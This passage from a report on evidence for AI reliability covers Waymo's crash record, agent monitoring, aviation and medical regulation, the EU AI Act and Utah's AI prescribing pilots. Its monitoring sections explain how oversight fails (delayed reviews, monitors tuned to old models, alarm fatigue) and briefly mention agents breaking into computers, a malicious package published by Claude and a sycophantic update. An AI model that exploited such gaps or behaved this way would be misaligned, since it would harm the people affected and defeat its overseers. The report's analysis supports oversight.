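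Even so, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli's figures show that this is easiest when inputs are rare and tests are quick. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for the same 10⁻⁹ requirement takes 16 days. They warn that such systems are unusual, and that checking whether each answer is correct may take much longer than producing it.

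Many requirements on AI agents are also less strict. A shop that handles 1,000 large refunds a day and tolerates one unapproved payment in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean cases, which take a month to collect. It can't use the same method to show that the agent will never leak the whole customer database, because one leak would be too many.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars offer the best public example of evidence from operation. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, start from a US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse requires:

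3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the company says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes with the human rate. It can compare more common outcomes:

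| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 |

This amounts to about 180 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the 1,020 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Chance can't plausibly explain such a difference. For serious injury crashes, the reduction was 95%.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion from earlier data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The result ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

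To make the data comparable, the researchers first had to remove duplicate reports and minor incidents that a human driver would never report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. They couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, which report crashes but not miles driven. The same problem affects AI agents, because you can't calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents without the number of runs. IIHS concludes that the current data collection system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless cars expand on a large scale.

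### The freeway pause

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

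The ban does not contradict the crash figures. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is specific to an environment, and that engineers can't use failures in one environment to predict reliability in another. A good record on city streets is therefore weak evidence of how a car will handle a closed freeway lane. Crash statistics also don't count a car that drives into a closure and hits nobody.

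The three cars also show why runs may not be independent. Copies of the same software may well make the same mistake at the same closure, which three human drivers would seldom do. A million miles in similar conditions can therefore provide less evidence than the rule of three suggests.

### What an update does to the evidence

This was the second time that year Waymo had paused freeway rides. After similar incidents in May, it had stopped the rides, made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July. Observation had revealed the problem, but according to the regulators, the cars kept entering construction zones after the changes.

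Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except by running the system for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Strictly speaking, each repair resets the count of failure-free runs to zero.

Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, makes a related objection to Waymo's record. The company constantly changes its software and vehicles, so the technology on the road today may differ from the technology that drove many of the recorded miles. Suppose a release drives 20 million miles before the next one replaces it. If it has no crashes with serious injuries, the upper bound is 0.15 per million miles, which is below the human rate of 0.21. For deaths, the bound would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the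 human rate. Those miles could therefore be enough to show that the release causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers, but not that it causes fewer deaths.

Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology, and that recent miles make up more of the record because the fleet has grown. Before each release, it tests the new version against acceptance criteria. It uses the pooled road record to check that process, not to approve new software. This division is sensible, but confidence in the process also requires a long record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight good releases.

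More of the old evidence still applies if engineers make small changes. This works better for ordinary software than for a language model, because further training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The developer can still test the new model on recorded cases and release it to a few users first. These measures reveal common faults quickly, but not the rare ones that only a long record could reveal.

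Replacing the model can also weaken the monitor. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that uses coding agents internally. When the company replaces its model, the agents' behaviour changes overnight, but the monitors are still tuned to the old model. The false positive rate and the share of harmful runs caught may both change, so the company has to measure them again.

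### Reviewing only a sample

When reviewing every run costs too much, a company can review a random sample. If it samples a share f of its runs and k runs are harmful, the chance that the sample contains at least one harmful run is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With a 1% sample and ten harmful runs a day, that chance is about 10% each day. The chance of having sampled at least one reaches 95% only after about 300 harmful runs, which takes about a month.

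Random sampling therefore suits frequent faults that do limited damage each time, such as flattery. It is a poor defence against rare, serious ones, such as an agent breaking into someone's computer once a year. The usual solution is to scan everything with a filter that uses little compute and examine only what it selects, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts. A company that does this depends on the filter, so it should also review a small random sample of the runs that the filter passed. It can also give more attention to agents with dangerous permissions, such as those that can delete a database rather than only read it.

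### Reviewing too late

Reviewing every run doesn't prevent harm if the review comes too late. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company whose published monitoring arrangements include a 30-minute delay. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that they monitored internal agents after a session ended, so the monitor's risk score could arrive after someone had merged the agent's code.

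Carlucci and colleagues identify two causes of a late shutdown. The warning may reach the responsible person slowly, or the person may see it immediately but have to follow a slow procedure before acting. A faster monitor fixes only the first problem. Companies could measure the total time from alert to intervention, and hold back irreversible actions until a check is complete.

### Human reviewers

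False alarms also affect the people who check them. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm checks 96 in an eight-hour day. If one alarm in 1,050 is real, the reviewer sees a real one about every 11 working days. After ten days of false alarms, it would be natural to expect the next one to be false too. Anthropic's reviewers, who dismissed some correct flags, had a similar problem.

Reviewers may also trust an automated system too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Carlucci and colleagues describe a version of it in code review, which they expect to affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time. When an agent submits its changes with an explanation, a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. Reading the code first might help, though the analysis relies on public documents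 and doesn't measure how large the effect is.

Alarm fatigue can weaken several safeguards at once. As the number of alarms grows, staff may make changes that each seem reasonable, such as granting more exceptions and removing monitoring rules that have never caught anything. But a rule against a one-in-a-million event should rarely catch anything, so the fact that it hasn't caught anything yet is weak evidence that the company doesn't need it.

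Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person who merely approves a computer's decisions may provide only a "veneer" of human oversight. They argue that some systems act too fast for anyone to supervise live, and that even the developers of complex software often don't understand the effects of changing it. A second reviewer can catch what the first carelessly missed, but adding reviewers doesn't help if none understands the system well enough to recognise the fault.

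A company can test its reviewers by secretly adding known harmful cases to their queue. This measures how many they catch and makes real alarms less surprising. It also adds to their workload, and artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

### Computing cost and wrongful refusals

A classifier that checks every message as it passes needs computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that blocks attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. The paper reports that the system added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At 10 million requests a day, that would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day.

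Both figures have improved considerably. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) screens all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. With this and other changes, the system used one-fortieth of the compute of a version that ran the second classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of requests. At ten million requests a day, that would still be 5,000 refusals, most of them probably of harmless requests.

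Cost therefore seems a weaker objection to constant monitoring than it was in early 2025, at least for this kind of content. Checking an agent may cost more, because the monitor may have to read hours of earlier actions to judge the next one. A wrongful block can also do more damage halfway through a task than at the start of a conversation.

### Privacy

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets. In the example of 10 million runs, the fast monitor alone would lead staff to open about 10,000 harmless conversations a day. A false alarm therefore takes away some of the user's privacy as well as five minutes of the company's time.

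Automation can protect some privacy. A program can read every conversation and show staff only the ones it flags, with names removed. Research on general patterns can report group summaries, as the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations did. But an investigator who has to decide whether one person is planning a crime usually needs the details.

Deleting records quickly also protects users, but it prevents later searches. In August, Anthropic found its January break-in only because it still had the transcripts. Those were records of its own tests, but keeping customers' conversations for seven months in case a new kind of fault is discovered would be much harder to justify. A company could keep records of an agent's payments and deletions longer than the conversations that led to them.

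### Models that run on other people's computers

None of this helps a developer whose model runs on someone else's computer. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, for anyone to download. The developer then can't see the conversations or actions, and can't calculate a failure rate because it doesn't know how many times the model runs. Users can also remove any monitor that came with the model. Manheim and Homewood note that a user can reverse a model's safety training by training it further.

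Other people can still do some of the monitoring. A shop that downloads a model for its refund agent can check every payment as before. Companies that rent out computers can look for signs of abuse, and the targets of an attack can defend themselves, as PyPI did when it removed Claude's malicious package. But someone who deliberately misuses a model on a private machine has no reason to monitor it, and the targets may not notice until after the damage.

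Models with published weights are also harder to correct. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days because the model ran on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A developer can first offer the model only through its own service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. This would reveal common faults, but not what people do once they have removed the safeguards. To investigate that, the developer has to remove the safeguards itself and test what the model can do without them before publishing the weights.

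## What do regulators require before release and after it?

An airline can ground an aircraft and a manufacturer can withdraw a medical device, so regulators in both fields require some evidence before release and some afterwards. How much they require at each stage depends largely on how much harm the first failure could do and how often the product changes. An AI developer, by contrast, can't recall weights that it has published.

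### Aircraft software

Makers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA published in 2011. Regulators in the US and Europe accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Its requirements depend on the worst effect a fault could have. It sets 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and none for Level E software, which cannot affect safety.

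The central demand is traceability, which means that engineers link each requirement on the aircraft's systems to software requirements, then to more detailed requirements, and finally to the source code. The links must work in both directions, so that every requirement has code and all code traces to a requirement. Engineers also write the tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise.

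If the refund shop's payment software met this standard, engineers could trace the $500 rule to a specific comparison in the code and to tests with payments of $500 and $501. Suppose a programmer had added a line that raises the limit to $1,000 in December. Engineers could find that line either because it traces back to no requirement or because the tests would probably never run it.

A neural network breaks this chain because engineers can trace the program that multiplies its weights, but they can't trace a weight's value, such as 0.37, to any requirement. The European aviation regulator, EASA, addressed this in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. The paper replaces the missing links with "learning assurance", a set of requirements on the training data, the training process and the model's performance on new data. The developer must also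 define the operating conditions in which that performance holds. For a system like TaxiNet, these might include the time of day and the state of the runway.

EASA's guidance then calls for the system to check whether its inputs stay within those limits and to tell the crew when they don't. NASA's centreline study divided the work in the same way. EASA's guidance covers only models whose training ends before approval, so it doesn't cover a network that keeps learning in flight.

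After certification, the holder of the design approval must investigate failures in service and report dangerous ones. The regulator can then order operators to correct the fault or stop flying. Rushby would use monitors to provide some of the evidence for certification itself, but at present service experience is mostly used to correct designs that have already been certified.

### Medical devices that change after approval

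Freezing a model is awkward in medicine, where a developer may want to retrain it when hospitals buy new scanners. In the US, a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the maker obtain permission for specific changes in advance. The FDA's guidance recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
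2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a device finds polyps in video from inside the bowel, and its maker expects to retrain it for new cameras. The plan could require the retrained model to find at least 92% of polyps in a test on 500 new videos from at least three hospitals. If the model finds 91%, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker needs a new submission to have the device diagnose a different disease, however good the results are.

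An update weakens the evidence from earlier use, and such a plan partly solves this problem by requiring fresh evidence for each new version before it reaches patients. But someone has to foresee the change and choose a test that would reveal the damage. This is easier for a polyp detector than for a chatbot. An OpenAI update that made its chatbot sycophantic passed the company's tests because none of them measured sycophancy.

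Monitoring after sale is a separate duty. US device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. EU device law also requires surveillance after sale (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Component Testing*). The FDA's guidance on change control plans is final, but its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime is still a draft.

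Mirto and colleagues also mapped 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems. Of these, 105 dealt with behavioural evaluation and only 14 with temporal validity, meaning whether a system stays acceptable as it and its surroundings change. Researchers have therefore done relatively little work on how to produce the evidence that regulators are asking for.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies a similar division to AI in many fields. For systems that it classes as high-risk, three articles matter most here:

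- Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system before release against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it.
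- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, following a written plan.

Under Article 9, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants might decide before release that the program may wrongly reject at most 2% more women than men. Under Article 14, a recruiter must be able to overrule a ranking. Under Article 72, the provider would collect results from employers, and if the gap reached 5%, it would have to reassess the risk. The Act requires a threshold but leaves the provider the difficult choice of where to set it. The recruiter's power to overrule may also achieve little if 400 rankings arrive each day.

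These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives examples of each kind of system.

| Duties | Apply from | Date moved in 2026? |
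|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or border control | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Yes |
| High-risk systems built into products such as lifts or toys | 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| New general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No |
| The European Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No |

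The developers of the most capable models therefore already have duties under the Act, while the provider of the recruitment program has another year to prepare. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties also combine checks before release with monitoring afterwards. The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, developers write their own criteria for what is acceptable.

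Outside auditors could check whether a developer meets its criteria, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a model, its software or its users can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding lapse automatically when an important one fails. This extends assume-guarantee reasoning from a water tank to a company. Their proposal would work well for assumptions such as "the company has not replaced the model", but less well for "staff take alarms seriously", which no program can easily check.

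### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a more gradual arrangement. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Prescribing normally requires a medical licence. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for a single product, for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees.

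The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the limits on an app that prescribes acne treatments. A patient answers questions about their health and scans their face from five angles with a phone. The app then calculates how severe the acne is and proposes a treatment. It can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as azelaic acid, and never pills. It must stop or pass the case to a person if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the treatment unsafe.

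These limits are the specification. Ordinary software can enforce the list of drugs exactly, whatever the AI recommends. The rule about severe acne is less reliable because it depends on the AI's reading of the photographs. If the AI scores a severe case as moderate, the rule lets it through. The rule about pregnancy works only if the patient knows that she is pregnant and says so.

Physicians do most of the monitoring, and their role shrinks in three stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's timetable:

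| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

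Some accounts describe the final check as weekly, but the state's own rules require a monthly sample of at least 10%.

To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed cases in which the AI should have stopped, and written approval from the state. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. As in the Simplex architecture, a trusted fallback takes over, but it must be ready to handle the full workload. If the pilot grew to 20,000 prescriptions a month, a team that normally checked 2,000 would suddenly have ten times as many to review.

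### What should justify each loosening

When physicians stop approving prescriptions beforehand, a mistake can reach the patient and go undetected for up to a week. The evidence should therefore show that mistakes are rare and that a week's delay in catching one does little harm. The choice of drugs supports the second point, since most skin reactions to an acne cream are reversible.

The evidence that mistakes are rare is weaker. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. The absence of serious adverse events is even weaker evidence, because drugs this mild would rarely cause one even if the AI chose badly. The stopping rules need a separate test. If only four of the first 100 patients should trigger one, an AI that misses half of such patients would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The state should therefore also want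 results from several hundred staged cases, including pregnant patients and severe acne photographed in poor light. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could help if enough of them were like these.

Agreement is also a good measure only if the physicians decide independently. To limit automation bias, they could record a diagnosis and treatment before seeing the app's answer. The company should count disagreements by seriousness, because choosing a slightly weaker cream matters less than missing a different disease.

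The move to sampling is a bigger step, since physicians will then review most prescriptions only if something prompts them to. The extra evidence should show that problems come to light without a full review. For example, the company could compare the mistakes physicians found among the first 600 or so patients with those the patients reported themselves. If patients reported only three of 12, a review of side effects and a 10% sample would probably miss most later mistakes. Nolla's weekly check-ins may help by sending patients whose skin isn't improving to a clinician. But acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so the 12-week minimum for the first two stages leaves little time to learn how the later patients fared.

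In an older Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals since January 2026. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system's recommendations matched those of physicians in more than 99% of cases before the launch. During the pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* The two sets of cases may not be comparable, but the lower agreement during the pilot is a reason not to rely on company tests alone. The system would also fail Nolla's 95% threshold if agreement were measured before the second review, but pass if it were measured afterward.

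Utah has since tightened Doctronic's criteria. Originally, the whole system could advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medications needs 250 of its own, so a long record with blood pressure pills no longer counts as evidence about antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs from the permitted list. It made these changes to the specification while physicians were still checking every renewal.

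### The argument over staged release

The best argument for Utah's approach is that it produces evidence from real patients while physicians can still stop a mistake. In Nolla's first stage, two physicians approve each prescription, so it may get more scrutiny than one from an ordinary appointment. Waiting would also leave patients with the problems that Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, described to KSL: too few health workers, long waits and high prices.

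Critics object that the state is exposing people to a risk that nobody has adequately tested. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards and strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes each agreement as a "controlled test". This is a good defence of the first stage, but it doesn't justify the later ones, in which the AI acts before anyone checks its decision. The state has since involved a working group from the board in reviewing proposals.

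Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts accept AI prescribing in principle but want standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, notes that doctors need years of education, testing and training to get a licence. Medicine also uses staged release for new doctors, who work under supervision and gain independence gradually. But they have already passed broad examinations, which give some reason to trust them with cases their supervisors haven't seen. A good record with 600 acne patients is weak evidence of how the AI would handle an unfamiliar rash. A mistake in the AI can also affect every similar patient at once.

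The state's principle is to be less willing to test a use as the potential harm grows and becomes harder to undo. Acne cream is a good candidate by that standard, and Nolla's patients give informed consent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The same approach is much harder to defend for an agent that could break into other people's computers, because those people have not agreed to take part and returning to human review would not undo the damage.
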